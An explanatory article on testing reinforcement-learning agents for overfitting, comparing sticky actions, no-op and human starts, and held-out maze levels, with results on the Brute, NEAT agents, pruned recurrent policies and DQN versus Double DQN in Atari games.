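# Sticky actions and random starts as tests of overfitting in reinforcement learning

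## What the tests change and what overfitting means here

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Researchers report the agent's performance as a score, which for a long time they mostly measured in the same environment where the agent had trained. A high score there may come from skill or from memory of details peculiar to that environment. An agent that depends on such details is overfitted.

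Two common checks disturb the training environment and measure how the score changes. With sticky actions, the environment occasionally repeats the agent's previous action instead of using the new one. With random starts, the episode begins in a state the agent is not used to. Both checks leave most of the environment unchanged, so an agent can still earn points from what it memorized about the unchanged part.

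### One small maze

In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) built a family of grid mazes to study this problem. The easiest is a room of 9 × 9 cells, empty except for five objects. Two are worth +1 each, two are worth −1 each, and the fifth is a key that is worth 0.1 and ends the episode. At each step the agent moves up, down, left or right, or stays where it is. It loses 0.01 points each time it walks into a wall. If it has not reached the key after 200 steps, it loses a point and the episode ends. The maximum score is 2.1, which the agent gets by collecting both good objects, avoiding both bad ones and finishing at the key.

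The standard mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function r, and a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In the maze, a state records the walls, the objects that remain and the agent's location. Under the transition rule, "right" always moves the agent one cell to the right unless a wall is in the way. Zhang and colleagues add a distribution P₀, from which the first state of each episode is drawn. An episode is one run from a first state to an end, and its score is the plain sum of its rewards.

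A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. It is written π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. The maze agents use a neural network that takes in a picture-like grid of the walls, objects and agent, and outputs a probability for each of the five actions.

A level is one fixed configuration of the environment. In the maze, a random seed generates the level and sets the starting position of everything in it, including the agent. The same seed always gives the same level, so an agent with ten training levels plays the same ten arrangements repeatedly.

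### Why the training environment supplied the score

In image classification, researchers routinely hold back some images for testing. The definition of a Markov decision process does not require a second environment for this purpose. The aim is to maximise the expected score in a single environment, and an agent that keeps learning for as long as it acts has no separate test phase.

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) applied this view to the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), a platform on which agents play dozens of Atari 2600 video games through an emulator. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, they recommended reporting the average score over the last episodes of training, 100 of them in their own benchmarks, with no separate evaluation phase. They did so because much earlier work had evaluated the best policy found at any point in training, which hides how unstable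 the learning was. But a score taken during training is, by design, measured in the training environment.

Researchers using Atari also had little opportunity to test agents on levels they hadn't trained on, because the platform long offered only one version of each game and couldn't generate new levels. Machado and colleagues did recommend choosing an algorithm's settings on some games and testing it on others, which guards against tuning the algorithm to the suite. But on each test game, the agent still learns from scratch and is scored on that same game.

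### Replaying and reacting

The Atari console had no source of randomness, and the original ALE was fully deterministic. Every episode of a game began in the same state, and the same actions always led to the same outcome. An agent could therefore play in a very crude way, with an open-loop policy, which is a fixed sequence of actions played regardless of what the agent observes. A closed-loop policy instead chooses each action based on what the agent currently observes.

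In a deterministic environment with a single starting state, the score does not show whether an agent is reacting to states or repeating a fixed sequence of actions. If a closed-loop policy makes no random choices, replaying its actions from one episode produces the same states in the same order and the same score. The best fixed sequence is therefore exactly as good as the best reactive policy, and an algorithm can search for the sequence directly. The Brute, a search program that Machado and colleagues used to show the platform's weakness, does this.

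Open-loop and closed-loop policies behave differently when a move fails. Suppose the maze route begins with four moves down and five to the right, and one of the downward moves fails. The open-loop policy follows the rest of its route one cell too high and misses every object it was meant to collect. A closed-loop policy can use its current position to correct the error by moving down again.

Whether replaying a memorised action sequence counts as overfitting depends on what the score is meant to measure. If the goal is only a high score in one deterministic game, memorising a sequence is a good solution. Machado and colleagues objected that an agent can seldom reproduce an exact series of states and actions outside the ALE, so a score earned by replay is evidence about little besides the emulator.

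Zhang and colleagues considered a different population, other levels from the same generator. They measured the generalisation gap, which is the average score on training levels minus the average score on held-out levels. A policy may perform well despite every slip on the levels it was trained on and still do very badly on a new one, so calling it "robust" or "overfitted" without naming the standard is confusing.

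### What each perturbation changes

| Perturbation | What it changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic policy sampling | The agent's choice of action | Execution of the chosen action, first state, level |
| Sticky actions | The action that the environment executes | The policy, first state, level |
| No-op starts | The first state, after a random number of "do nothing" actions | The policy, execution, level |
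| Human starts | The first state, taken from a person's play | The policy, execution, the game itself |
| Random spawning | The agent's location in the first state | The policy, execution, walls, objects and rewards |
| Held-out levels | The level | The policy, execution, the rules and the generator |

Stochastic policy sampling means drawing each action from the policy's own probability distribution instead of always taking the most probable one. If the network gives "right" a probability of 0.9 and "up" 0.1, the agent will go up one time in ten. Many training methods rely on this for exploration, and they often add a term that discourages the network from putting too much probability on one action. Its weakness as a test is that the agent controls the amount of randomness, so a policy that puts 0.999 on one action in every state is hardly affected. Uniform action noise, which replaces the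 chosen action with a random legal one with a fixed probability, applies the same amount of randomness to every agent. Machado and colleagues disliked it because one random move at the edge of a cliff can ruin an otherwise sound policy.

The three kinds of random start differ in how far they move the agent from familiar states. No-op starts make it wait for a number of steps chosen uniformly from 0 to k. In a deterministic game, this produces at most k + 1 different first states, and the game is still deterministic from there. In some games, waiting does nothing useful. Machado and colleagues give the road-crossing game Freeway as an example, and the maze is another, because nothing in it moves except the agent.

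Human starts reach much more varied situations because they start the agent partway through a game that a person has played. However, the resulting scores are hard to compare with scores from full games. A player can score up to 21 points in a full game of Pong but fewer from a late position, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean worse play. The choice of human games may also introduce bias.

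Researchers use these workarounds because the Atari emulator gives them little control over the state of a game. In a maze, they can place the agent in a random cell. This random spawning leaves the level's walls, objects and rewards unchanged.

Held-out levels come from the same generator as the training levels but from seeds the agent never trains on. Zhang and colleagues reserved a separate pool of seeds for these levels. During training, an additional worker played them with the latest version of the network and sent nothing back to it. They could therefore track the agent's score on unseen levels alongside its training score throughout, without the network learning from those levels.

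### Two definitions of sticky actions

Sticky actions need more care, because two different rules go by the name. Let aₜ be the action that the agent proposes at step t, Aₜ the action that the environment executes, and ς the stickiness, usually 0.25. The formula that Machado and colleagues print repeats the action the agent last proposed:

Aₜ = aₜ with probability 1 − ς, and Aₜ = aₜ₋₁ with probability ς.

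The other rule repeats the action the environment last executed:

Aₜ = aₜ with probability 1 − ς, and Aₜ = Aₜ₋₁ with probability ς.

Suppose the agent proposes "right" and the environment executes it. The agent then proposes "down" and after that "left", but both times the random draw selects repetition. Under the last-proposed rule, the environment executes right, right, down. Under the last-executed rule, it executes right, right, right. An old action can therefore be repeated for several steps under the last-executed rule, whereas the executed action is never more than one step old under the last-proposed rule.

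The text around the printed formula fits the last-executed rule. Machado and colleagues require that the executed action depend only on the agent's present choice and the action the emulator executed before it. They also remark that if an agent keeps proposing the same new action, the wait until it is executed follows a geometric distribution. The last-proposed rule could not produce such a wait, because by the next step the previous proposal is already the new action. Under the last-executed rule the remark is correct, and the chance of exactly k repetitions of the old action before the new one is executed is ςᵏ(1 − ς). The article prints (1 − ς)ᵏς, with the two probabilities exchanged. At ς = 0.25 the new action takes effect at once 75 per cent of the time, after one repetition about 19 per cent of the time, and after two about 5 per cent.

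According to its documentation, the ALE uses the last-executed rule. The Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, the platform's reference page, gives a default probability of 0.25 that the previously executed action runs again during the next frame, whatever the agent chose. The Farama Foundation's *Environments*, a companion page for people who run the games from Python, describes the same rule. Zhang and colleagues instead followed the printed formula. Their maze experiments used the last-proposed rule by default, and they tested the last-executed rule separately as an "alternative".

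The choice between the last-proposed and last-executed rules makes a modest difference at a stickiness of 0.25 but a very large one near 1. Near 1, the last-proposed rule delivers nearly every action one step late, which may barely affect an agent in a slow-moving maze, whereas the last-executed rule keeps the environment repeating the first action it executed.

The same value of ς can also disturb an agent more in one environment than in another. Atari agents commonly choose one action for every four frames, and the ALE draws afresh at each frame until the new action goes through. With ς = 0.25, the chance that a decision has no effect during any of its four frames is 0.25⁴, or one in 256. In the maze, each step is a whole move, so a quarter of the agent's changes of direction don't happen on the step when it chooses them. According to the Farama Foundation, 0.25 was chosen because it was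 the highest value at which human play-testers noticed no lag in the controls.

An agent under sticky actions can still abandon an action it has chosen, which it could not do if the noise were a random delay. In Q\*bert, a game about hopping around a pyramid, the player loses a life by hopping off the edge. An agent that sees the edge coming can switch to "do nothing" before it lands, and the switch will probably take effect in time. With a delay, the game would still carry out the old action. In *Introducing the ALE 0.6*, Bellemare presents sticky actions as a remedy for "frame-perfect" policies, which depend on pressing a button at exactly the right instant.

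Anyone comparing published Atari scores should check which repeat probability was used. The Farama Foundation lists 0.25 for the current "v5" versions of the games and zero for "v4", so two results on the same game may come from a noisy environment and a deterministic one.

### Three expected scores

The perturbations become easier to compare when they apply to one and the same policy. Split the first state of a maze episode into two parts: the level ℓ, which covers the walls, the objects and their rewards, and the agent's location x. Let x(ℓ) be the location where level ℓ normally starts the agent. Write G(ℓ, x, ς) for the expected score of the policy when it starts at x in level ℓ with stickiness ς, averaged over all the random draws in the episode. The ordinary training score is then

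J_train = the average of G(ℓ, x(ℓ), 0) over the training levels,

and the scores under the three tests are

J_sticky = the average of G(ℓ, x(ℓ), ς) over the training levels,

J_start = the average of G(ℓ, x, 0) over the training levels and over random locations x,

J_held-out = the average of G(ℓ, x(ℓ), 0) over the held-out levels.

The generalisation gap is J_train − J_held-out. Sticky actions change the last argument of G and random starts change the middle one, but both averages still run over the training levels. Only J_held-out puts a new level into the first argument. The formal notation makes this easy to miss because Zhang and colleagues treat the level as part of the first state, so a held-out level and a random spawn are both "new first states". However, random spawning replaces only one component of the state and leaves the others, which the agent may have memorised, unchanged.

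The two noisy scores guarantee little about J_held-out, because a closed-loop policy can do well on both purely from memory. In the 9 × 9 room the agent can be in at most 81 cells, and each of the four objects other than the key is either still there or gone, which makes 81 × 16 = 1,296 states per level. Ten levels have fewer than 13,000 states between them, and a policy could store the best move for each one in a table. The observation shows the whole room, which identifies the level, so the policy can look up the right row. It would score perfectly from any starting cell. It would also recover from sticky actions, since the table has an entry for whatever cell a repeated move leads to. The table has no entries for an eleventh level, so J_held-out could take any value.

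Experiments are needed to show whether trained networks behave anything like this table. The count shows only that high scores under noise do not establish skill on new levels.

A drop from J_train to J_sticky does not by itself prove that the agent relied on memory, because the noise makes the task harder for any agent. Even a perfect maze player will sometimes slide onto an object worth −1. The fair comparison is between this drop and what a competent agent loses under the same noise. J_start can also reveal a failure that J_held-out misses. If a generator always placed the agent in the top left corner, a policy could do well on every new level and still fail when started in the bottom right.

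A game that exists in only one version has one training level and no held-out levels, so J_held-out is undefined. This largely explains why Atari researchers turned to noise.

### Noise that prevents and noise that detects

Zhang and colleagues distinguish two uses of each noise technique. Researchers can add the noise during training as a regulariser, which is meant to prevent overfitting. Or they can train the agent without noise and add it only at evaluation, in the hope of detecting overfitting.

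The two uses need different measurements. To test whether sticky actions prevent overfitting, one trains one agent with them and another without, then compares the two on held-out levels. To test whether they detect overfitting, one takes agents trained without them and checks whether J_sticky drops for those with poor J_held-out. Success in one use does not imply success in the other, because training with noise might improve performance on new levels even if testing with noise doesn't show which agents perform well there.

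Mixing the two also changes what a score means. If an agent trained under sticky actions, J_sticky is just its training score, because the noise was part of the environment in which it learned. Machado and colleagues recommend this arrangement, with sticky actions in both training and evaluation. It suits the Farama Foundation's stated purpose for the feature, which is to separate research on optimising a single trajectory from research on robust control. An algorithm that can only optimise one sequence of actions will do badly from the start, because the sequence can play out differently each time. This arrangement tests the learning algorithm, and a good result doesn't show how the finished policy would cope with a disturbance it hadn't encountered in training.

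## Agents that replay an action sequence: the Brute and memorizing-NEAT

*The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) describes how programmers, who often wanted unpredictable play, achieved it on a console with no source of randomness. Games commonly generated "random" numbers with a linear feedback shift register, which computes each number in a long, fixed series from the one before. The series always started from the same seed, stored in the cartridge's read-only memory, so programmers advanced it once per frame, even during the title screen. Because a person takes an unpredictable time to press the start button, each game began at an unpredictable point in the series. Other games drew their randomness from the player's actions.

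A computer program removes both sources, because it can start on the same frame every time, and if it repeats its actions, the numbers repeat too. Resetting an Atari emulator can leave different values in its timers, registers and memory, depending on the game, but according to Machado and colleagues, the ALE contains code that removes these differences and guarantees a single starting configuration. They call an environment "reproducible" if it is deterministic, runs in episodes and always starts in the same configuration. In a reproducible game, a sequence of actions that an agent has tried once will give the same result on every later attempt.

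### How the Brute finds its sequence

The Brute is a search algorithm built on that property. It searches a tree of histories, where a history h = a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, … lists every action since the start of the episode and the observation that followed each one, which includes the reward. The Brute treats every distinct history as a separate state, even when two of them end with the same picture on the screen. The root of the tree is the empty history at the start of an episode, and each action leads from one node to a longer history.

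Because the game is deterministic, the Brute needs only one sample per state-action pair to learn what the action does. In a game with chance events, it would need many samples to estimate the outcome probabilities.

After each episode, the Brute works backwards from the last node to the root. Let q̂(h, a) be the highest total reward that it has so far obtained by taking action a after history h and playing on to the end. An action that it has never tried has the value −∞. For the others,

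q̂(h, a) = r + max over b of q̂(h′, b),

where r is the immediate reward, h′ is the history that the action leads to, and b ranges over the actions available there. At the end of the game the future is worth zero. This is bottom-up dynamic programming, in which the algorithm computes each value from the values one step later. Only the nodes on the path just played can change, so the work grows in proportion to the length of the episode. The result is a lower bound on the best achievable reward, because an untried branch may hold something better.

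Suppose the first episode scores 300 points, 100 before the tenth decision and 200 from then on. In the second episode, the Brute follows the same path for nine decisions, tries a different action at the tenth and finishes with 350. At that node, the new action has a value of 250, compared with 200 for the old one. The backward pass carries the improvement up to the root, and the next episode follows the new path. If the new path had finished with 280 points, the Brute would have stored a value of 180 for the new action and gone back to the old path.

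The Brute makes such detours rarely. It usually takes the action with the highest value, and with a small probability it picks one at random from the 18 joystick actions. That probability falls as the number of visits to a node grows, so the early part of the path settles down while the search continues further along. Machado and colleagues justify this narrow search by observing that single actions have little effect in most Atari games. An agent gains more by pursuing one promising line of play than by examining every alternative at every step. (Their description of the algorithm gives the random-action probability as 0.05/log(n + 1) after n visits, but their list of settings has 0.005/log(n + 2), so the rate they actually used is uncertain.)

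The Brute in effect replays the best action sequence it has found so far. It does not recognise objects such as ships, cars or balls. It uses observations only to label the branches of its tree, and in a deterministic game these labels are redundant because the actions already determine them.

Replaying an action sequence was enough to beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games, according to a count that Machado and colleagues take from *The Arcade Learning Environment*, a 2015 extended abstract by Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues. The abstract presents the platform as a way to evaluate general, domain-independent AI, but on those 45 games an agent could outscore the leading method without learning anything it could use off a memorized path.

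### The same algorithms with and without noise

Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with two established learning algorithms. A Deep Q-Network (DQN) uses a neural network to estimate from recent screens how much future reward each action will bring. Sarsa(λ) with Blob-PROST features makes the same kind of estimate using a weighted sum of hand-designed features, which record patches of colour on the screen and their relative positions in space and time.

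Each algorithm learned for 50 million frames under each setting, ς = 0 and ς = 0.25, and chose an action every five frames. The scores below are averages over the last 100 episodes of learning. The Brute and Sarsa had 24 trials each and DQN had five.

| Game | Brute, ς = 0 | Brute, ς = 0.25 | Sarsa, ς = 0 | Sarsa, ς = 0.25 | DQN, ς = 0 | DQN, ς = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
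| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

In Asterix, the Brute had the best score of the three agents without noise and by far the worst with it, losing 96 per cent, while DQN lost 11 per cent. In Space Invaders, it scored about twice as much as either of the other two agents without noise, but lost 90 per cent of that score with noise. Its smallest loss was 62 per cent, in Beam Rider. Freeway adds little evidence, because the Brute hardly scored there even without noise.

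Sarsa also lost 18 per cent in Asterix and 19 per cent in Space Invaders. These drops are too large to be due to chance. The one in Space Invaders is more than seven times its standard error, based on the spread between trials. Machado and colleagues also found that, in Breakout, Gopher and Pong, both DQN and Sarsa scored lower under sticky actions than in earlier published results. Sticky actions therefore lower the scores even of algorithms that do not replay a sequence, but the Brute's losses are much larger.

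The Brute scored 308 points in Asterix by searching with sticky actions throughout learning, not by replaying the 6,909-point path under them. Its program could handle chance events in principle, since it estimated transition probabilities from the outcomes it had seen. But whenever a repeated action changes the screen image, the agent is in a different history, so the tree branches on chance as well as on the agent's choices. The probability of reaching any particular history shrinks exponentially with its length. Before long the Brute will usually be at a node it has never visited, where all 18 actions have the value −∞ and it can only choose among them at random.

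Even at ς = 0, DQN and Sarsa could not have relied on a fixed action sequence, because both explored by taking a random action at one decision in a hundred. An episode could last up to 18,000 frames, or 3,600 decisions, so a full-length game included about 36 random actions. The comparison shows that sticky actions defeat an algorithm that exploits determinism and have only a small effect on two that had little chance to exploit it. It doesn't show whether a neural network would learn to replay a sequence if replaying worked.

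### Why such a short delay is enough

A stickiness of 0.25 sounds mild, and for a player who can react, it is. Repeating the previous action makes no difference while the agent keeps choosing the same one, so only changes of action matter. Each change takes effect on time with probability 0.75. The probability that a sequence with 20 changes runs exactly on time is

0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.003,

or about 0.3 per cent. After three changes it is already below one half. A path found by random search is likely to change action at nearly every decision, and at five frames per decision, 20 changes take 100 frames, which is less than two seconds of play.

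The delays themselves are short. With a frame skip of four, the old action is still running in the first frame of a new decision with probability ς, in the second with probability ς², and so on. The expected number of late frames is therefore

ς + ς² + ς³ + ς⁴ = 0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0156 + 0.0039 ≈ 0.33.

On average, the new action loses a third of a frame out of four. The waiting-time formula was printed in 2017 with ς and 1 − ς exchanged, which would put the loss at about two frames out of four and make sticky actions a much harsher test.

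An agent that looks at the screen can correct a slip of that size at its next decision, but one that replays a fixed sequence can't. If the game uses the player's actions to generate random numbers, one late frame can also change what the enemies do for the rest of the game.

The 0.3 per cent figure is the chance of an exact replay, but a sequence can sometimes score well without one. Late actions do no harm in parts of a game where timing hardly matters. In the extreme case, a policy always chooses the same action, and Hausknecht and Stone point out in a footnote that repetition would not affect it at all. Sticky actions therefore expose only those open-loop policies that depend on timing.

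### Two evolved agents that had stopped learning

Hausknecht and Stone tested two agents after training had ended, which makes their experiment a better guide to detecting memorisation. Both agents came from earlier work on neuroevolution, which evolves neural networks by variation and selection. Memorizing-NEAT had evolved on fully deterministic games, and Hausknecht and Stone describe it as known to memorise action sequences. Randomized-NEAT had evolved on the same games, but with a random action on one frame in 200. It scored lower than memorizing-NEAT in undisturbed games but handled noise better.

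Memorizing-NEAT and randomized-NEAT each played all 61 games that the ALE then supported, under three kinds of noise at various strengths. A good kind of noise was one that lowered memorizing-NEAT's scores but not randomized-NEAT's. Noise that affects neither agent's scores can't be used to detect memorization, and when noise lowers both, a low score might mean only that the game has become harder.

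No-op starts of 0 to 499 frames (up to about eight seconds) changed memorizing-NEAT's score in every game except Pitfall, where it scored zero with or without them. They also considerably reduced randomized-NEAT's scores, and Hausknecht and Stone suggested that such starts may be too harsh. Random actions sharply reduced memorizing-NEAT's scores even at a rate of 0.005 per frame, a tenth of the rate other researchers had been using. Randomly repeating the previous action hurt memorizing-NEAT just as much but had very little effect on randomized-NEAT, so it met the criterion best. Machado and colleagues treat this kind of noise as equivalent to sticky actions.

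The criterion depends on randomized-NEAT being a sound player, which the experiment did not establish. The agent evolved with small random disturbances to its actions but, as far as the description goes, always started from the same state. If it had come to rely on that state, its losses under no-op starts correctly revealed overfitting. The scores are not enough to tell whether the agent had overfitted or the test was too harsh. This training also favours repeated actions over no-op starts in the comparison.

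The measurements are also coarse. Hausknecht and Stone put 61 games on one scale by converting each score to a z-score, the number of standard deviations from that game's average. This hides how many points an agent lost, and they evaluated the games only once under each condition. The large difference between the two agents is credible, but small differences between kinds of noise are not very reliable.

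### One sequence for each start

Machado and colleagues objected to no-op starts for nearly the opposite reason. They considered such starts too lenient because "Brute-like methods still perform well". Both judgements can be right because they concern different situations.

Memorizing-NEAT evolved from one starting state and then had to play from others without further learning. The Brute, by contrast, would learn with the no-op starts in use. Each number of no-ops produces a different deterministic game, and the ALE supplies an initial frame before the agent acts. If waiting has changed that frame, the Brute can grow a separate branch of its tree for each start and store an action sequence in each. If waiting has changed nothing, one sequence works for every start. The Brute could handle any short, fixed list of human starts in the same way.

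How well this works depends on the number of starts. Fifty million frames allow about 2,800 episodes of the maximum length. If the waits range from 0 to 30 frames, the Brute gets about 90 such episodes for each start. If they range from 0 to 499, it gets between five and six, which is very few for a search that improves its path one detour at a time. Shorter episodes would allow more attempts in both cases but wouldn't change the ratio between them. Machado and colleagues give no scores for the Brute under no-op starts, so their remark is a prediction, which is reasonable for short waits but doubtful for long ones.

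The two papers also differ on Freeway. Machado and colleagues use it as their example of a game where initial no-ops have no effect, whereas Hausknecht and Stone found that scores changed in every game but Pitfall. Hausknecht and Stone's longer waits may explain the difference.

### Design goals and alternatives

Machado and colleagues had three goals for sticky actions. First, the executed action should depend on nothing older than the action executed just before it. This keeps the departure from a Markov decision process as small as possible, because adding that previous action to the state restores the Markov property. Second, the noise should not change the difficulty of the games for algorithms that do not exploit determinism. Third, it should be easy to add to the ALE without altering the emulator. Sarsa's lower scores with sticky actions suggest that the second goal was only approximately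 met.

Hausknecht and Stone left open whether the environment should overwrite the agent's action or insert an extra one after it. Sticky actions overwrite it. The table shows how Machado and colleagues compared this design with the alternatives.

| Method | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| No-op starts | The agent keeps full control of its actions | Effect varies by game; deterministic after the start |
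| Human starts | Very different situations | Deterministic after the start; risk of bias in the choice |
| Uniform random actions | Same form as the usual exploration noise | Can wreck a sound policy with one move |
| Random frame skips | No interference with the choice of action | Agent must use frame skipping and cannot react during a skip |
| Asynchronous play | Naturally discourages reliance on determinism | Results differ between machines |
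| Sticky actions | Noise throughout the episode; reproducible results | Some loss of control for every agent |

Methods that change only the start of an episode do not prevent tricks that need exact timing. In Q\*bert, for example, an agent can exploit a bug with a perfectly timed series of actions even after a random start. Noise throughout the episode makes such tricks unreliable.

Random frame skips come closest to sticky actions. Each action lasts for a random number of frames between two limits. OpenAI's Gym, a widely used collection of environments, adopted this method. The action still takes effect the moment the agent chooses it, so the agent has perfect reaction time. Random skips also complicate discounting, which gives less weight to later rewards. Algorithms usually apply the discount once per decision, so the discount per frame becomes random when decisions vary in length.

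In asynchronous play, communication between the agent and the game has unpredictable delays, as it does with Minecraft, StarCraft and physical robots. The amount of noise depends on the hardware, and if communication is fast enough, the game becomes deterministic again.

### Trained networks that ignored the screen

The Brute's designers built it to exploit determinism. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, came across evidence that ordinary training can lead a neural network to the same kind of solution. They trained recurrent networks, which carry an internal memory from one step to the next, on six deterministic Atari games with a frame skip of four and no sticky actions.

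To find out what a network had learned, Koul and colleagues inserted two bottlenecks into it. One compressed the features the network extracted from each image into a short code of −1s, 0s and 1s, and the other did the same for the network's memory. They then ran the network and recorded which codes occurred and which followed which. This gave them a finite-state machine, a diagram of states with an action attached to each.

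For Bowling and Freeway, every image received the same code, so the network no longer had any information about the screen. Its scores still did not change, staying at 60 in Bowling and 21 in Freeway. Both policies were open-loop. The Freeway policy pressed "up" at every step. The Bowling policy played an opening sequence and then repeated a loop of actions, which Koul and colleagues say is not obvious to someone watching it play. The score does not reveal the loop either, because agents can also reach 60 when exact replay is impossible. In the benchmark by Machado and colleagues, Sarsa averaged about 64 in Bowling under sticky actions.

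The Freeway policy is the single-action case from the footnote. Sticky actions would not change its score of 21, even though its actions don't depend on the traffic. Only a comparison with the 32 points scored by DQN and Sarsa suggests that something is missing. The policy also shows that an open-loop policy need not be memorised, since "always go up" contains no details of any particular game. The Brute could have stored that sequence but never found it, and scored 1.1. The Bowling policy repeats a longer pattern of different actions, so sticky actions would probably affect it more, but Koul and colleagues did not test this.

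Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, went further with seven deterministic games: Bowling, Boxing, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They looked for decision points, the states in a machine where the next state depends on what the network observes. At each one they removed the least-used branch, sent the machine down the most-used branch instead, and measured the score. If the score held up, they left the branch out and moved on to the next.

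In all seven games, this pruning removed every decision point without lowering the score. One Space Invaders machine began with 102 decision points and still scored 1,820 with none. Pruning also reduced stronger policies to fixed sequences. These were trained with R2D2, a more recent algorithm, and scored around 381,000 or more in Seaquest, compared with 2,580 for the original policy.

In Pong, one machine reached a state once per point from which it entered one of three loops. Danesh and colleagues found that the ball starts in very slightly different positions in odd and even rounds, and that the network had come to treat the two cases differently for no useful reason. With only one loop left, the machine still scored the maximum of 21. An analysis of which pixels mattered most picked out the ball and the tips of the paddles, so an observer would naturally but wrongly conclude that the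 agent was tracking the ball.

Koul and colleagues had earlier interpreted their own Pong machine in the opposite way, as a policy that reacts to each image and needs no memory. Without noise, both interpretations can fit the same play.

The pruning result is also limited because a deterministic game always allows an equivalent open-loop policy. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that the networks could still have learned to use observations for strategy, and did not. However, they ran the pruned machines only in the deterministic games, so their test cannot distinguish a network that is unable to react from one that could react but never had to. Running the original networks under sticky actions would have helped distinguish them.

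Observations mattered more in the control tasks that Danesh and colleagues studied alongside the games. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart from a random initial state, pruning left two decision points, and both followed a sensible rule based on the pole's movement. In LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft with three thrusters, pruning left 184 of 195 decision points in one machine and 230 of 249 in another. These tasks differ from Atari games in many ways besides their randomness, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of randomness.

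In preliminary experiments with stochastic Atari games, the analysis did not produce readable machines, and different episodes passed through largely separate sets of states. Danesh and colleagues suggest two explanations but do not settle which is correct. Their method may be inadequate for such games, or the networks may have stored many open-loop patterns and responded to each new observation with the closest match. If the second explanation is correct, training with noise replaced one memorised sequence with many, and an agent could recover from a sticky action by switching to another stored sequence.

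## Deep Q-networks started from states they did not choose

A network that has stored many short patterns of play can score well as long as its games begin in the usual way. Human starts remove that advantage by beginning the agent's games at points a person reached. Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used human starts to measure how well an agent copes with states it may not have trained on. They recorded a professional player and sampled 100 starting points per game. The agent plays on from each one until the game ends or 108,000 frames (30 minutes) have passed, including the frames that the person played. Its score includes only the points it earns after taking over.

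The usual alternative to human starts is to begin with up to 30 no-ops. This gives at most 31 starting states, all from the opening moments of the game, and in a game like Freeway the wait may change nothing. A human start can be much further from the agent's own path, since the person may have cleared half the board or gone to places where the agent never goes. The network also doesn't learn during the test, so it can't store a separate action sequence for each start, as the Brute could if it learned with no-op starts.

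The results below describe algorithms that are about ten years old. It is unclear whether researchers still use human starts in 2025 and 2026.

### DQN and Double DQN under both kinds of start

The best-known comparison comes from van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*. They were trying to correct a bias in DQN. Training moves the network's estimate of future reward, Q(s, a), towards a target,

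r + γ max over b of Q⁻(s′, b),

where r is the immediate reward, γ is the discount on later rewards, s′ is the next state and Q⁻ is an older copy of the network. Taking the maximum favours whichever action the network has overrated. If m actions are equally good and the errors in their estimates are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, the maximum is too high by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average, or 0.89 for 18 actions. Double DQN chooses the action with the current network and takes its value from the older copy:

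r + γ Q⁻(s′, b\*), where b\* is the action with the highest Q(s′, b).

An action that one copy overrates need not be overrated by the other.

To compare games with very different scores, van Hasselt and colleagues used the normalised score (agent − random)/(human − random). A random player gets 0 per cent and the human professional 100. The table covers 49 games and includes Gorila, Nair and colleagues' version of DQN, in which 100 copies of the agent play in parallel to train one network.

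| Agent | Median, no-op starts | Mean, no-op starts | Median, human starts | Mean, human starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 93.5% | 241.1% | 47.5% | 122.0% |
| Double DQN | 114.7% | 330.3% | 88.4% | 273.1% |
| Double DQN, tuned | not given | not given | 116.7% | 475.2% |
| Gorila | 96% | 495% | 78% | 259% |

DQN's median fell by 49 per cent and Double DQN's by 23 per cent. Van Hasselt and colleagues took Double DQN's greater robustness as a sign that it generalises appropriately and that its solutions "do not exploit the determinism of the environments".

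The means are a poor guide to robustness because a few games dominate them. In Video Pinball from human starts, the professional scored less than the random player (15,641 against 20,452), so the denominator of the normalised score is negative. The formula gives Double DQN −2,670 per cent, but the published table has +2,670, an entry that adds about 54 points to Double DQN's mean. Without that game, Double DQN's mean is nearly the same for both kinds of start (230 and 223 per cent), while DQN's falls from 193 to 125.

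### Four reasons for a lower score

An agent might score lower from human starts for several reasons. It might have memorised a sequence of actions that no longer fits, or it might react to the screen but never have visited such states in training. The positions might also be harder for any player, or leave fewer points to win. Only the first two reasons count as overfitting, since the others would lower even a perfect player's score.

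The raw scores help to separate these causes.

| Game | DQN, no-op | DQN, human | Double DQN, no-op | Double DQN, human | Random player, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,012 | 125 | 15,150 | 5,285 | 165 |
| Beam Rider | 6,846 | 8,672 | 7,654 | 9,108 | 255 |
| Freeway | 30.3 | 25.8 | 31.8 | 26.3 | 0.1 |
| Pong | 18.9 | 16.2 | 21.0 | 17.7 | −18.0 |
| Wizard of Wor | 3,393 | 246 | 5,204 | 155 | 804 |

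In Freeway, DQN lost 15 per cent of its score, but the professional's reference score fell by nearly as much, from 29.6 to 25.6. Fewer available points could therefore explain almost all of DQN's drop, and its normalised score stayed just above 100 per cent.

In Pong, Machado and colleagues' example of a game where these starts leave fewer points to win, Double DQN's score dropped from a perfect 21.0 to 17.7. The tuned version averaged about 19.1 from the same starts, so at least that many points were available. Fewer available points can therefore explain at most 1.9 of the 3.3 points that Double DQN lost, and worse play explains the rest.

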